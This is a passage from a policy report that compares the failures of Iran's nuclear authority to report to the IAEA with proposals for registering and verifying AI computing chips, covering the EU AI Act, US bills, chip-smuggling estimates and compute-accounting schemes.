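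By November Iran was asking for more than safety. Kazem Gharibabadi, a deputy foreign minister, said on 15 November that inspectors would not reach the damaged plants until the war had ended permanently and Iran's conditions had been met. Four days later, at the Board, the Western governments accused Iran of "stonewalling" (Murphy, 2026, *West presses Iran at IAEA to let inspections resume at bombed nuclear*). Grossi proposed smaller steps, which the Agency said "could pave the way to normal safeguards implementation" (Hürriyet Daily News).

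On 29 November Mohammad Eslami, the head of the AEOI, said the Agency could not demand inspections while it refused to condemn the strikes, according to The Times of Israel's *Iran says UN watchdog cannot demand inspections without condemning strikes* (2026). He also denied that Iran had put plants underground to hide them, saying it had done so to protect them from attack, as JNS's *Iran* reported. He claimed that all of Iran's nuclear facilities had been under the Agency's supervision, but no inspector had ever entered the new plant at Isfahan.

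## Why Iran's reporting authority did not report

Iran's reports came from the AEOI, which also built and ran the plants they described. A 1974 law made it responsible for building and operating nuclear power plants, finding and processing uranium, supervising other institutions' nuclear work, drafting the rules for that work and representing Iran at the IAEA, according to the IAEA's *Integrated Regulatory Review Service Mission to the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2010). The head of the AEOI is also a vice president of Iran. Aghazadeh held both posts when he wrote to the IAEA in October 2003, and Eslami held both in September 2025, according to Baghishov (2025), in *Iran presses for transparent protocols to inspect threatened nuclear sites*.

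The AEOI therefore knew about most of what it left out. It may have failed to report because it had orders from higher up, because other organisations kept work from it, or because it feared that reporting would bring sanctions.

### The regulator inside the AEOI

Iran's nuclear regulator, the Iran Nuclear Regulatory Authority (INRA), is part of the AEOI. It has departments for safeguards, nuclear safety and radiation protection. In 2010, shortly before the Bushehr reactor started up, eight senior regulators from seven countries reviewed INRA for the Agency, but they looked only at how it regulated the safety of power plants.

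The reviewers had no doubt that INRA was "de facto independent" from the AEOI, but they thought its position inside the AEOI "looks like a potential conflict of interest". The head of the AEOI nominated INRA's president, and the president of Iran made the appointment. INRA's project funding came through the AEOI's budget plan. INRA told the reviewers that this caused little difficulty because the AEOI's chairman supported its requests.

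That support is easier to rely on in safety than in safeguards. The AEOI and its regulator both want a reactor to run without accidents, but an honest safeguards department might have to tell a foreign inspectorate that its parent organisation had broken an international agreement.

It is also unclear whether INRA existed when Iran did most of the unreported work. IAEA's *Islamic Republic of Iran* (2022), a country profile that the AEOI coordinated, dates INRA's establishment to 1975. The reviewers wrote that the changes within the AEOI that created INRA began in the mid-1990s. If they were right, Iran had finished the plutonium experiments and most of the conversion work before those changes began, according to its own dates.

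INRA had drafted a law that would have made it legally independent, and the reviewers urged Iran to pass it promptly. Ten years later, Rezaei Pish Robat (2020), a researcher at the AEOI's own institute, wrote in *International requirements of nuclear regulatory body* that the AEOI still both operated and regulated nuclear plants, which impaired the regulator's independence. He noted that the AEOI's organisation chart called the regulator a "centre", which under Iranian administrative rules means a subordinate unit. The 2022 profile calls INRA independent, but its list of Iran's main nuclear laws does not include one establishing INRA, and it gives an AEOI email address for INRA.

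### Decisions taken above the AEOI

The fullest inside account of who decided on secrecy comes from Hassan Rouhani, who was secretary of the Supreme National Security Council and later Iran's president. He gave it in a speech to a state council on culture, and a Tehran journal printed the speech in September 2005. The Iran Primer's *Rouhani in his own words* dates the speech to mid-2005, but Iran Watch dates it to 1 November 2004. The earlier date is more likely, because Rouhani ended by telling his listeners to break their fast, and the last Ramadan before publication fell in October and November 2004.

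According to Rouhani (2005), in *Beyond the Challenges Facing Iran and IAEA Concerning the Nuclear Dossier*, the AEOI handled the technical and political aspects of the case until the summer of 2003. It also chose Iran's representative at the Agency, with the president's approval. From about 1999, the leadership had given it more money and exempted it from ordinary spending procedures. When the Board began to press Iran, the AEOI argued that the matter was unimportant and could be settled in Vienna by the AEOI itself. The Foreign Ministry warned of serious trouble, and the Supreme National Security Council took up the case.

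A group Rouhani called the heads of the ruling system decided to disclose Iran's past nuclear work. They saw that Iran could be referred to the UN Security Council whether it gave a complete account or withheld one. Rouhani sought a promise from the three European governments to resist a referral. In November 2003 the IAEA recorded that Rouhani had told ElBaradei on 16 October that Iran would disclose everything in the following week. Aghazadeh's letter was dated 21 October.

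This sequence suggests that the AEOI needed political approval to admit the centrifuge tests, the laser work and the plutonium, but it does not show that the leadership had ordered each omission. The AEOI had admitted some of its conversion experiments in August and early October, before Rouhani's announcement. The leadership's disclosure was also incomplete, since the October letter left out the P-2 centrifuge.

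Rouhani said the secrecy was deliberate. When a member of the council remarked that Iran should have done all this in secret, he replied, "This was the intention, this never was supposed to be in the open." But his examples were the plants at Isfahan and Natanz, most of which Iran could lawfully have built without telling the Agency. He said much less about the experiments with undeclared uranium, which were the actual breaches. He did not say who had made the original decision, and he had reason to blame the AEOI for the early mistakes because he was defending his own negotiations.

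His account is least reliable about Iran's honesty. Asked whether Iran had lied, he said it had always told the truth but had sometimes been late. Yet Iran had falsely blamed leaking valves for the missing UF6. The IAEA wrote in November 2003 that "State authorities" had used this story to conceal the loss, without saying which authorities.

Iran was also careless with some of its secrets. Rouhani said the Agency had obtained a student's dissertation about a secret test that his professor had run in Tehran. Another scientist had published a paper in an international journal on unreported work. A well-organised effort to deceive would probably have stopped both. Carelessness could explain why Iran failed to report some small experiments, but not why it recorded uranium as lost while 4 kg of irradiated targets lay buried at the Tehran centre.

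Ali Akbar Salehi, who headed the AEOI when Iran negotiated the 2015 nuclear deal, described a clearer case of secrecy approved at the top. The deal required Iran to fill the core vessel of the Arak reactor with cement, which ruined the tubes that would have held the fuel. In a television interview translated in MEMRI's *Iran's Nuclear Chief Salehi* (2019), Salehi said that Iran had bought an equal number of spare tubes and hadn't told the other side, which would have demanded that Iran fill those with cement too. He said only the Supreme Leader, Ali Khamenei, had been told.

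If this is true, the AEOI's head could hide equipment from the rest of the government with the leader's approval. But the basic safeguards agreement covers nuclear material and the design of plants, not a stock of empty tubes. The purchase is better evidence of how Iran negotiated than of why it left uranium out of its accounts.

### Work that other organisations ran

The AEOI's officials may have known too little about the work at Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan to report it. The Physics Research Center, which the Agency has linked to Iran's defence ministry, worked at Lavisan-Shian, and organisations outside the AEOI ran Varamin and Marivan.

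But this explanation does not fit the failures the Agency listed in 2003, because the imported uranium, the laser laboratories and Kalaye Electric all belonged to the AEOI.

The AEOI probably knew something even about the outside sites. The Agency traced the uranium metal at Lavisan-Shian to AEOI laboratories in Tehran. Someone there must have handed it over, although the head of the AEOI may not have known. The seized draft order on weapon-grade enrichment was meant for him to sign, so if it is genuine, someone expected him to know about the weapons project.

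From 2019 the AEOI could no longer claim ignorance, because the Agency had told Iran where it suspected undeclared uranium. The AEOI could have asked the organisations involved. Over the next six years Iran offered explanations involving a sodium sulphate factory, a scrap business and saboteurs, but it never reported nuclear material at those locations.

Some Iranian officials do seem not to have known that the imported centrifuge parts carried traces of enriched uranium. Rouhani said that the politicians and some of the technical staff were unaware of it, and that they had welcomed the inspectors' sampling because they expected it to clear Iran. His account is hard to believe of the AEOI staff who resisted sampling at Kalaye Electric for months, but it is plausible of Rouhani, who took charge of the case only after inspectors had taken the samples.

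### Sanctions, sabotage and the wording of the rules

Aghazadeh gave the AEOI's own reason for its silence in his letter of October 2003. He asked the IAEA to take into account Iran's "concerns and constraints", above all its fear that full disclosure would bring more "illegal sanctions" against its nuclear programme. In a 2005 statement, which the IAEA published, Iran described its nuclear industry as the achievement of 25 years of "deprivation and sanction". Rouhani likewise told his audience that Iran had kept quiet partly because the West would have denied it materials.

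Iran had good reason to fear losing suppliers, since it had lost its foreign contract for the Isfahan conversion plant and some of its laser parts. A report to the Agency that mentioned a purchase could have exposed the seller to pressure. Yet Iran declared the Isfahan plant and still built it. The fear of losing suppliers also explains little about uranium that had been in Iran for years, because by 1998, when Iran recorded the Isfahan losses, nobody could have cancelled the shipments of 1977 and 1982.

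Iran also defended its failure to report with its own reading of the rules. In a speech broadcast four days before the Board's finding in September 2005, Ali Larijani, who had replaced Rouhani as chief negotiator, said that Iran had to notify the Agency only 180 days before feeding UF6 into a plant, according to MEMRI's *The West Should Learn the Lesson of North Korea* (2005). That was largely correct for Natanz, but it did not excuse the failure to report the gas tests at Kalaye Electric or the plutonium work.

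Iran's claim that it did not have to report is also hard to reconcile with its claim that it stayed silent for fear of sanctions. If it had honestly believed it had no duty to report, it would not have needed fear of sanctions as an excuse.

Fereydoon Abbasi, who headed the AEOI from 2011 to 2013, also cited fear of sabotage as a reason for withholding information. In a 2014 interview with the Iranian newspaper Khorasan, he said that if an inspector honestly reported that a pump had not yet arrived, foreign intelligence agencies would find the manufacturer and either block the sale or tamper with the pump. MEMRI's *Former Iranian Atomic Energy Organization Director* (2014) quotes him as saying that Iran therefore handed over design information only after the fact. He said Iran also hid the main warehouse of the Arak reactor for several years because it had information that someone might attack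 the building with a missile.

Abbasi had good reason to fear such attacks. He survived a bomb in Tehran in 2010, and Israel killed him in the strikes of June 2025. His claim that the Agency's reports guided the saboteurs is much harder to check, since foreign intelligence services could also have learned of Iran's purchases through its suppliers. The dates only partly fit his account, because Iran began withholding design information in 2007, three years before the world learned of Stuxnet, the computer virus that damaged centrifuges at Natanz. In its 2007 letter, Iran had objected that parliament had not ratified the stricter rule. Abbasi also mentioned ratification, but he said sabotage was the underlying reason.

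Two years earlier, Abbasi had told the newspaper Al-Hayat that Iran sometimes put out false information. Reports differed on whom he had admitted to deceiving. Ynet's *Iran atomic chief admits Tehran misled IAEA* reported that Iran had "occasionally" given the Agency false information. The Jerusalem Post reported that Iran had targeted foreign intelligence services such as Britain's MI6, and that the false information had then entered discussions at the Agency. Physics Today's *Iran claims to provide false information about nuclear program because of spies* (2012) noted that he had not said who received the information or what it was.

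The newspapers' quotations from Abbasi support the narrower reading. He said that Iran sometimes showed weaknesses or strengths it did not have, and that this later became evident in talks with the Agency. He was admitting that Iran deceived spies, which makes it more plausible that Iran also made false statements to the Agency, but he did not identify any declaration as false.

### South Korea's undeclared experiments

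In South Korea, the ministry that reported to the Agency was separate from the scientists who broke the rules. On 23 August 2004, the government told the Agency that researchers at the Korea Atomic Energy Research Institute had enriched uranium with lasers in early 2000, and said it had learned of this only in June 2004. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Republic of Korea* (2004) records the government's statement that only the institute's president had authorised the work, which involved some 14 scientists. They started with 3.5 kg of natural uranium metal and produced 200 milligrams of enriched uranium, which averaged about 10% uranium-235 and reached 77%.

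*South Korea's Nuclear Mis-Adventures* (Kang, Suzuki and Hayes, 2004) explains why the institute confessed. South Korea's Additional Protocol took effect in February 2004, which gave the science ministry 180 days to send the Agency a much fuller declaration. Inspectors would then be able to take samples at the institute. The scientists concluded that they could no longer keep the secret and told the ministry in late June. The ministry told the Agency within about two months.

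The separation helped only at the end. For more than four years, the ministry had not discovered the laser work on its own. South Korea refused the Agency's requests to visit the laser centre in December 2002 and April 2003, and when it let inspectors in in March 2004, it did not allow them to take samples. Throughout, it maintained that the laser programme used no nuclear material. Either the ministry believed the institute without checking or it knew more than it later admitted.

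The plutonium case reflects worse on the ministry. In 1982 scientists at the institute dissolved a small assembly of irradiated uranium to study how to separate plutonium, and the next year South Korea reported the assembly as discarded and never irradiated. Inspectors found two suspicious particles in 1997 and asked South Korea about them in December 1999, but it did not admit the experiment until March 2004. Kang and colleagues thought the ministry had not known until 2003, but the Agency's questions in 1999 should have prompted it to look. The ministry's August 2004 declaration also omitted some uranium metal production, which inspectors found themselves.

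The Board never found South Korea in non-compliance. Global Issues' *The Week the IAEA Applied a Nuclear Double Standard* (2009) called this unequal treatment, noting that Iran had used 8 kg of uranium metal in similar laser experiments. The comparison is fair for the experiments themselves, and South Korea enriched its uranium to a much higher level than Iran did. But South Korea was not building a hidden enrichment plant, and it volunteered the laser work before inspectors proved it, whereas Iran usually admitted its experiments after the Agency had evidence that contradicted its denials.

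### What an independent regulator could have changed

The Agency's safety standards say that a nuclear regulator should be separate from any organisation whose interests could unduly influence its decisions. Rezaei Pish Robat applied this to safeguards, citing the Agency's 2012 guide for governments on implementing safeguards agreements. In his view, a regulator that shares its management and budget with the operator is not effectively independent. Iran's safeguards agreement does not require this independence and only lets the Agency consider how independent the operators are when it plans inspections.

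An independent regulator would have made the most difference where false reports were possible only because nobody checked the AEOI's figures, and much less where the country's leaders wanted secrecy or the military controlled the site.

| What Iran left out | Who knew | What an independent regulator might have done |
|---|---|---|
| Uranium written off at Isfahan | The AEOI's chemists and accountants | Asked to see the residues, and noticed that a laboratory declared closed since 1987 had worked until 1993 |
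| Uranium imported in 1991 | The AEOI and the supplier | Found the cylinders, if it could search the stores at the Tehran centre |
| Centrifuge tests at Kalaye Electric | The AEOI and its subsidiary | Asked what the workshop did, if it knew of the place |
| Fordow | The AEOI and the officials who gave it the site | Insisted on early notice, though the leadership could have overruled it |
| Lavisan-Shian, Varamin and Marivan | Mainly organisations outside the AEOI | Very little without access to the sites |

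Since 2025 Iran's leaders have tightened their control over reporting. The Supreme National Security Council decides whether cooperation with the Agency complies with the law that parliament passed after the first attacks. But it bases this judgement on reports from the AEOI, as Eslami said in Eghtesad Online's *Interaction with IAEA in Conformity with Iran's Parliamentary Law* (2025). A regulator with its own staff and legal standing could give the council a second account, but the council could still forbid it to send that account to the Agency.

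Two regional systems take some of this control away from national governments. In the European Union, nuclear operators send their accounts to the European Commission under the Euratom treaty of 1957. The Commission's own inspectors check the accounts, and the Commission reports to the Agency. Argentina and Brazil set up a joint inspectorate in 1991, after each had developed enrichment outside international inspection. Each country's inspectors check the other's plants, so the people examining a country's accounts work for neither its operators nor its government.

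Either arrangement would have made it harder for the Isfahan write-offs to go unnoticed. But regional inspectors also work mainly from what operators declare, and they have missed things. In 1968 about 200 tonnes of uranium concentrate, sold with Euratom's approval, vanished on a voyage from Antwerp to Genoa. Euratom noticed only months later, and the cargo is widely believed to have gone to Israel.

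Argentina and Brazil could inspect each other because both governments had decided to end their rivalry and open their nuclear plants. Iran had no partner for mutual inspections. Iraq ran a secret nuclear weapons programme until 1991, and Pakistan and Israel never joined the NPT.

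## Who would report AI compute, and to whom

The European Commission collects nuclear accounts from Europe's plant operators and also receives notices about the largest AI models. Developers must notify it when training a model takes more than 10²⁵ operations (single additions or multiplications). Regulators use this computing power, or compute, as a stand-in for risk because they often learn what a model can do only after its developer has trained it, as Belfield (2024) pointed out in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*.

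### Why governments consider counting chips

The largest models need thousands of specialised chips running for months. Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip, can perform about 10¹⁵ operations a second at most. If training uses 40% of that speed, which is a plausible assumption, the European threshold works out as follows:

10²⁵ ÷ (4 × 10¹⁴ per second) = 2.5 × 10¹⁰ chip-seconds ≈ 290,000 chip-days

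That is about 2,900 chips for a hundred days. At 10²⁶ operations, the usual threshold in American rules, it is about 29,000.

Very few companies can supply such chips. Belfield noted that many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three companies, while each of the sensitive goods under nuclear export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers. The power demand is also hard to hide. He estimated that a training run of 2 × 10²⁹ operations, which might be possible by 2030, would need about 5 gigawatts, as much as a city of a million people uses. The machines are also concentrated in two countries. Gomes (2026), in *The Open-Weight Paradox*, cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI cluster performance and China about 15%.

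Belfield's case depends on more compute continuing to produce better models. He acknowledged that it would be much weaker if developers found far more efficient methods or learned to spread training over many sites. Al Ramiah, Koopmanschap and colleagues (2025), in *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance*, expect efficiency gains to make any fixed threshold out of date, and suggest adjusting the threshold whenever a model matches earlier performance with less compute. Better software cannot reduce the amount of uranium a bomb needs. Gomes adds that anyone who downloads a published model can strip out its safeguards with a few dozen training examples, which no compute threshold would catch.

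### Reporting rules that exist, and one that lapsed

Under the European Union's AI Act, the Commission presumes that a model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations poses a systemic risk, though the developer can dispute this. The developer has two weeks to notify the Commission, which can also designate a model as a systemic risk on its own initiative. The notice concerns one model and does not list the developer's chips or data centres.

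The United States came closer to a compute registry. In October 2023, President Joe Biden's Executive Order 14110 required companies to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations to the Commerce Department. It also required owners of any computing cluster capable of 10²⁰ operations a second, or about 100,000 H100 chips at top speed, to report its location and capacity. In September 2024 the department proposed a rule that would have made the reports quarterly, but it had not adopted the rule when President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025. He could end the reporting requirement alone because Congress had never written it into law.

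Several states have since passed their own laws, which the lawyer Jonathan Tam summarises in a guide for companies (Tam, *United States*). California's took effect in January 2026. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10²⁶ operations, and requires the larger ones to publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services. New York's law takes effect in January 2027, and Illinois will require annual independent audits from 2028. California uses compute only to decide which developers the law covers, so the state does not learn where their chips are.

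The main federal commitment is an accord that the heads of leading AI companies signed with Trump in September 2026. It is voluntary, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). On 3 December the White House said the signatories would hire external auditors by the end of the month and aim to have board committees review their compliance by 31 January, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). These milestones concern model safety and the companies' internal controls, not how many chips they own.

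In China, providers of public generative AI services must register with the Cyberspace Administration, but the filing doesn't cover the computing centres behind those services. Belfield noted that a draft Chinese AI law also used a compute threshold, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) reported that the government had retreated from its stricter safety proposals.

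### The bills before Congress

In early December 2026, Congress had three main bills on the most advanced AI models, and none had become law. Each would create a regulator in the Commerce Department with power to block dangerous models, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July, would create a register of developers. The version described in the *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) would require a developer to register if it had trained a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, earned over $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI over three years. An under secretary of commerce would keep the public list. The largest developers would also have to hire a licensed private verifier, who could see their unredacted records at any time. Because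 the verifiers would be checking their own clients, the bill evidently treats their independence as a risk, and it requires an annual report to Congress on whether they remain independent of the industry.

The under secretary could raise the compute threshold by rule, but the summary lists no power to lower it. A developer that learned to train a dangerous model with 9 × 10²⁵ operations could stay off the register.

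Trahan has since reworked the bill. The July text would have barred states from imposing new duties of the same kind, but her November outline would keep stronger state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Obernolte had not signed on to the changes.

Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act, introduced on 3 December, would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Like the FRONTIER Act, it would rely on independent organisations to do the checking.

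The SAFE AI Act would put government evaluators inside companies to test models before anyone, including the company's own staff, used them. Its sponsors, two Democrats and a Republican, published an outline on 19 November (Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs, *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation*, 2026). According to Hashim and colleagues, the bill would let a Commerce Department centre set limits on "inputs to the development of frontier models". Compute is the most obvious input, and the centre could not enforce a limit on it without knowing how much each developer used. Most of the bill's measures would take effect after 18 months.

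A fourth bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, sets its training threshold in dollars. It would cover systems that cost more than $100 million to train at US cloud prices and earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. If renting an H100 costs $2 an hour, $100 million buys 50 million chip-hours, or about 7 × 10²⁵ operations at the speed assumed above. As chips become cheaper, the same $100 million will buy more compute, so larger training runs will fall below the threshold. The bill covers only systems offered to other people, so a company could train a powerful model and use it internally without reporting anything.

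| Rule or bill | What triggers it | Who reports, and to whom | Who checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, in force | 10²⁵ operations | Developer, to the European Commission | The Commission |
| US order of 2023, revoked in 2025 | 10²⁶ operations, or a cluster capable of 10²⁰ a second | Developers and cluster owners, to the Commerce Department | The department, by written questions |
| California's law, in force | 10²⁶ operations | Developer, to the Office of Emergency Services (incidents) | The state attorney general can sue |
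| FRONTIER Act, July text | 10²⁶ operations, plus revenue and spending | Developer, to the Commerce Department | Private auditors and licensed verifiers |
| MONITOR Act | Release of an advanced model | Developer, to the Commerce Department | Independent organisations |
| SAFE AI Act, draft | Use or release of a frontier model | Developer, to the Commerce Department | Government evaluators |
| AI Kill Switch Act | $100 million in training costs and $500 million in revenue | Operator, to the Homeland Security Department (incidents) | The department |

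Only the revoked order asked for a list of computing sites.

### Proposals modelled on the IAEA

None of the American laws or bills provides for sending figures to an international body. In 2024, Belfield proposed creating such a body, an International AI Agency that would certify each government's system for regulating AI companies. Companies would report to their governments, and the agency would monitor the governments. Only countries with a certified system could import advanced chips, under an agreement modelled on the NPT. Each chip would have a unique number in a registry, and auditors would later check a random selection.

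*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) starts with governments' own declarations. Each government would report where its AI chips were, and foreign inspectors would visit the data centres, count the chips and install cameras to show whether any were removed. The method needs no new technology, so inspections could begin as soon as governments allowed them.

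Counting chips does not show what they are doing, so Scher and Thiergart also propose "compute accounting". Each data centre would record its chips' work, and inspectors would verify part of the record, for example by rerunning some of the jobs. The data centre would then have to show that the unverified time was too short for a forbidden training run. Suppose a site has 10,000 H100s, and inspectors can verify 95% of their time over 90 days:

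10,000 chips × 24 hours × 90 days = 21.6 million chip-hours

5% of 21.6 million ≈ 1.1 million chip-hours unverified

A run of 10²⁵ operations would need about 6.9 million chip-hours, so this site could not have hidden it. Ten such sites would have about 10.8 million unverified chip-hours, which would be enough if the developer could split the training among them. The unverified time is much like material unaccounted for (MUF) in a nuclear plant's accounts, where a small percentage of a large flow can also be enough for a weapon.

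Baker and colleagues propose that verifiers check that declared computing is what the government says it is and that no undeclared computing is taking place, much as the IAEA checks whether a state's reports are correct and complete. The proposal combines security features in the chips, devices that tap the links between chips, power meters and other sensors, whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence. Each method should eventually be able to work without the others. But Baker and colleagues expect that states could evade the technical methods until researchers make substantial progress, and that only the methods that rely on people could start soon.

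Al Ramiah and colleagues want a global registry that tracks chips from factory to user, with sellers checking their customers' identities. Its purpose is more drastic than the IAEA's, since it would let governments halt all training above a set limit. Gomes proposes a body "functionally analogous, though not identical" to the IAEA, which would rely on chips that can certify what they run. He does not want this body to restrict the publication of models, because many poorer countries have few chips and depend on models that others have trained.

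### From the company to the international body

| Step | Nuclear material | AI compute |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps the first record | Plant operator | Data centre owner, cloud company or AI developer |
| Collects the records | National office, which in Iran was part of the AEOI | Commerce Department or European Commission, for the few things companies must report |
| Receives the government's declaration | IAEA | Nobody yet; an international agency in the proposals |
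| Can expose an unreported purchase | Governments of exporting countries | Chip makers and governments that license exports |
| Rules on a breach | IAEA Board, then the UN Security Council | No international body |

In the United States, private companies own most AI compute, so the government could pass on their figures in good faith and still be wrong. South Korea's ministry may have made the same mistake when it repeated its laser scientists' denials. But a government official has less reason to protect a separate company than the AEOI had to protect itself.

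That advantage is smaller if the government has interests in the company. The Commerce Department, which would supervise developers under all three main bills, also licenses chip exports. By 11 May 2026 it had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers, though none had shipped, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). Its agents had also spent months investigating Megaspeed, a Singapore data centre company and Nvidia customer, for suspected smuggling. The Justice Department took over the case after Nvidia's lawyers contacted the agents. A Commerce spokesman said his department had followed proper procedure. In November Trump personally lobbied Nvidia's board to reinstate its chief executive, so the White House was promoting the company whose sales records would be the best way to check a registry.

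The government is also a customer of AI companies. In March 2026 the administration designated the AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk during a dispute over the government's access to its models, according to Axios' *Dems drafting AI guardrails for autonomous weapons, domestic spying* (2026). An official who wants better access to a model has a reason to be lenient or harsh with its developer, regardless of whether the developer's reports are accurate. The government also owns part of the chip maker Intel, having taken a stake of about 10% in August 2025.

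The Energy Department could also end up testing its rivals' models. A 2025 bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal would have the department test the most powerful models, according to Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI*. Its laboratories run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and might train models of their own. Belfield suggested that the United States and its allies might run the largest training projects jointly with companies, which he thought could be safer and more legitimate than leaving them to companies or a single state. But the American government would then help to build the systems it reported on, as the AEOI did.

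### Military and intelligence data centres

Military computing falls largely outside the existing rules. The EU's AI Act does not apply to systems used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes. The FRONTIER Act's July text excluded "lawful federal activity" from its definition of catastrophic risk. It would also cover only developers "operating in interstate or foreign commerce", which describes a company much more clearly than an intelligence agency's data centre.

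Companies' data centres raise a harder question, because the same chips can serve a hospital and an intelligence agency on the same day. A government could exempt the intelligence agency's jobs, but inspectors doing compute accounting would then see unexplained chip-hours and have to rely on the government's explanation. Iran's safeguards agreement addresses a similar problem by requiring Iran to notify the IAEA before it withdraws nuclear material from safeguards for permitted military use.

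The NPT's exemption of the five nuclear-weapon states from full safeguards is a poor model for an AI agency. Two of those states, the United States and China, have about 90% of the AI computing power that Gomes cites, so an agency that copied the exemption would have very little left to inspect.

### The United States, China and the supply of chips

Scher and Thiergart suggested reading their work as an answer to how the American and Chinese governments could verify each other's compliance with an AI agreement. Pressure for such tools has grown since then. In July 2026, more than 1,300 employees of leading AI companies, including chief executives, asked the US government to support an international effort to develop ways to pace automated AI development, according to the Office of Rep. Whitesides.

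But Baker and colleagues found lawmakers in both countries backing away from strict rules on large-scale AI for fear of falling behind. They also saw a possible bargain. If inspectors could verify how China used American chips, the United States could replace broad export bans with narrower limits, and its companies could sell more.

American policy was moving away from that bargain in late 2026. On 16 November the Commerce Department issued a rule aimed at Chinese developers who rented restricted chips in data centres abroad. Lawmakers also wanted to add chip restrictions to the annual defence bill. One of the proposals, the AI OVERWATCH Act, would permanently bar Chinese customers from buying the most advanced chips or using them remotely, according to Lau and colleagues. Belfield's plan relies on access to chips to persuade governments to accept inspection, and under a permanent ban the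 United States could no longer offer China that access.

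## Would a compute registry catch what Iran hid?

If the United States, China and other governments agreed to register their AI chips anyway, each would list every advanced chip with its serial number, owner and location, and an international agency would check the lists. Iran's omissions suggest which entries might be missing or false. To find them, the agency would usually need a record from a source other than the reporting government.

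| What Iran did | Counterpart in a compute registry | Best independent check |
|---|---|---|
| Left out uranium imported in 1991 | Chips bought and never registered | Chip makers' sales records and customs data |
| Had 70 kg of uranium exempted for twenty years | Military clusters left off the list | Sales records, which would still include the chips |
| Wrote off uranium as process loss | Working chips recorded as failed | Inspection of the scrapped chips |
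| Made centrifuge parts in a workshop it did not have to declare | Clusters just below the reporting size | Totals for each owner instead of each site |
| Reported Fordow about two years late, or more | Data centres announced late | Satellite images, building permits and grid connections |
| Never declared sites that other organisations ran | Data centres run by other agencies, or rented abroad | Intelligence, whistleblowers and the host country's registry |

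### Unregistered purchases

Neither Iran nor China reported the 1991 uranium sale, so the IAEA had nothing to compare with Iran's accounts. AI chips are harder to buy without leaving a record, because so few companies make them. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) points out that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors and that only three firms make the fast memory AI chips need.

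Outsiders can also estimate sales from company accounts. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI computing, estimates Nvidia's shipments from its quarterly revenue and chip prices, then compares the result with Nvidia's statement that by October 2025 it had shipped 4 million Hopper chips, the generation that includes the H100, and 3 million of the newer Blackwell chips. According to Koopmanschap and Barten, Epoch has traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to the companies that own them. They expect further tracing to leave about a million chips with no known owner, which is their rough upper limit on the size of the largest hidden cluster.

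A chipmaker's records identify the first buyer, but the chips may then pass to someone else. The best evidence of this comes from China, where US export controls have barred sales of the most advanced chips since 2022. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that computing power equal to 660,000 H100 chips had been smuggled into China by the end of 2025. That would be about a third of China's AI compute and 3% of the world's. The 90% range is 290,000 to 1.6 million.

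Indictments and press investigations account for nearly 300,000 of these, mostly in two cases, and prosecutors have not yet proved many of the allegations in court. The rest depends on what share of smuggling is assumed to come to light. Epoch used a middle value of 25%, based partly on research on tax evasion, and a range of 10% to 80%. It also multiplied the number of dealers in China by their likely sales and got about 700,000. This is a useful cross-check, although both methods rely on much of the same reporting. For 2024 alone, CNAS (2025), a Washington think tank, had estimated about 140,000 smuggled chips.

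Investigators found some of the missing chips by comparing two records, as the IAEA does. Megaspeed, the Singapore company under US investigation, had imported at least 136,000 Nvidia processors, according to reporting that Epoch quotes, but Nvidia had catalogued only about 86,000 at its sites:

136,000 − 86,000 = 50,000 processors unaccounted for

The same subtraction is used to calculate material unaccounted for (MUF) in a nuclear plant, and a discrepancy does not prove diversion in either case. US officials announced no charges against Megaspeed or its chief executive when they confirmed their criminal investigation, according to Business Today's *US launches criminal probe into Megaspeed over suspected semiconductor export violations*.

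Another check compares purchases with the space and power available to run them. Super Micro, an American server maker, sold about $2.5 billion of servers to OBON, a Bangkok company, and prosecutors allege that the servers went to China. Officials say Nvidia should have noticed that OBON lacked the 100 megawatts (MW) of data-centre space needed to run them, according to Engadget's *NVIDIA's smuggling problem is getting worse*. Nvidia replied that a start-up's growth plan is no "red flag". That is fair at the time of sale, since a company may buy servers before its building is finished. The operators of a registry could settle the matter a few months later by asking where the servers were.

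Customs records allow a third comparison, similar to the IAEA's quarterly matching of uranium transfers. Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* found that China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. Epoch considers the gap consistent with more than $3 billion of smuggled chips, but customs services often classify or value the same goods differently, which could also cause such a gap.

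Chipmakers' records will become less useful as China produces more of its own chips. Nvidia's sales figures do not include processors that a Chinese factory delivers to a Chinese ministry.

### Exempt military clusters

The IAEA could ask Iran to account for its exempted uranium in 1998 because it had approved the exemption and knew the original quantity.

A registry could treat military chips the same way, recording their number but not their use. Sales records would let the agency roughly check the number, but not whether a military cluster was running weather forecasts or training a model above the agreed limit. A government could also move chips between exempt and civilian halls, so inspectors would have to count them at the boundary, which few defence ministries would welcome. A compute registry would be a weaker remedy for this omission than for any of Iran's others.

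### Working chips recorded as failed

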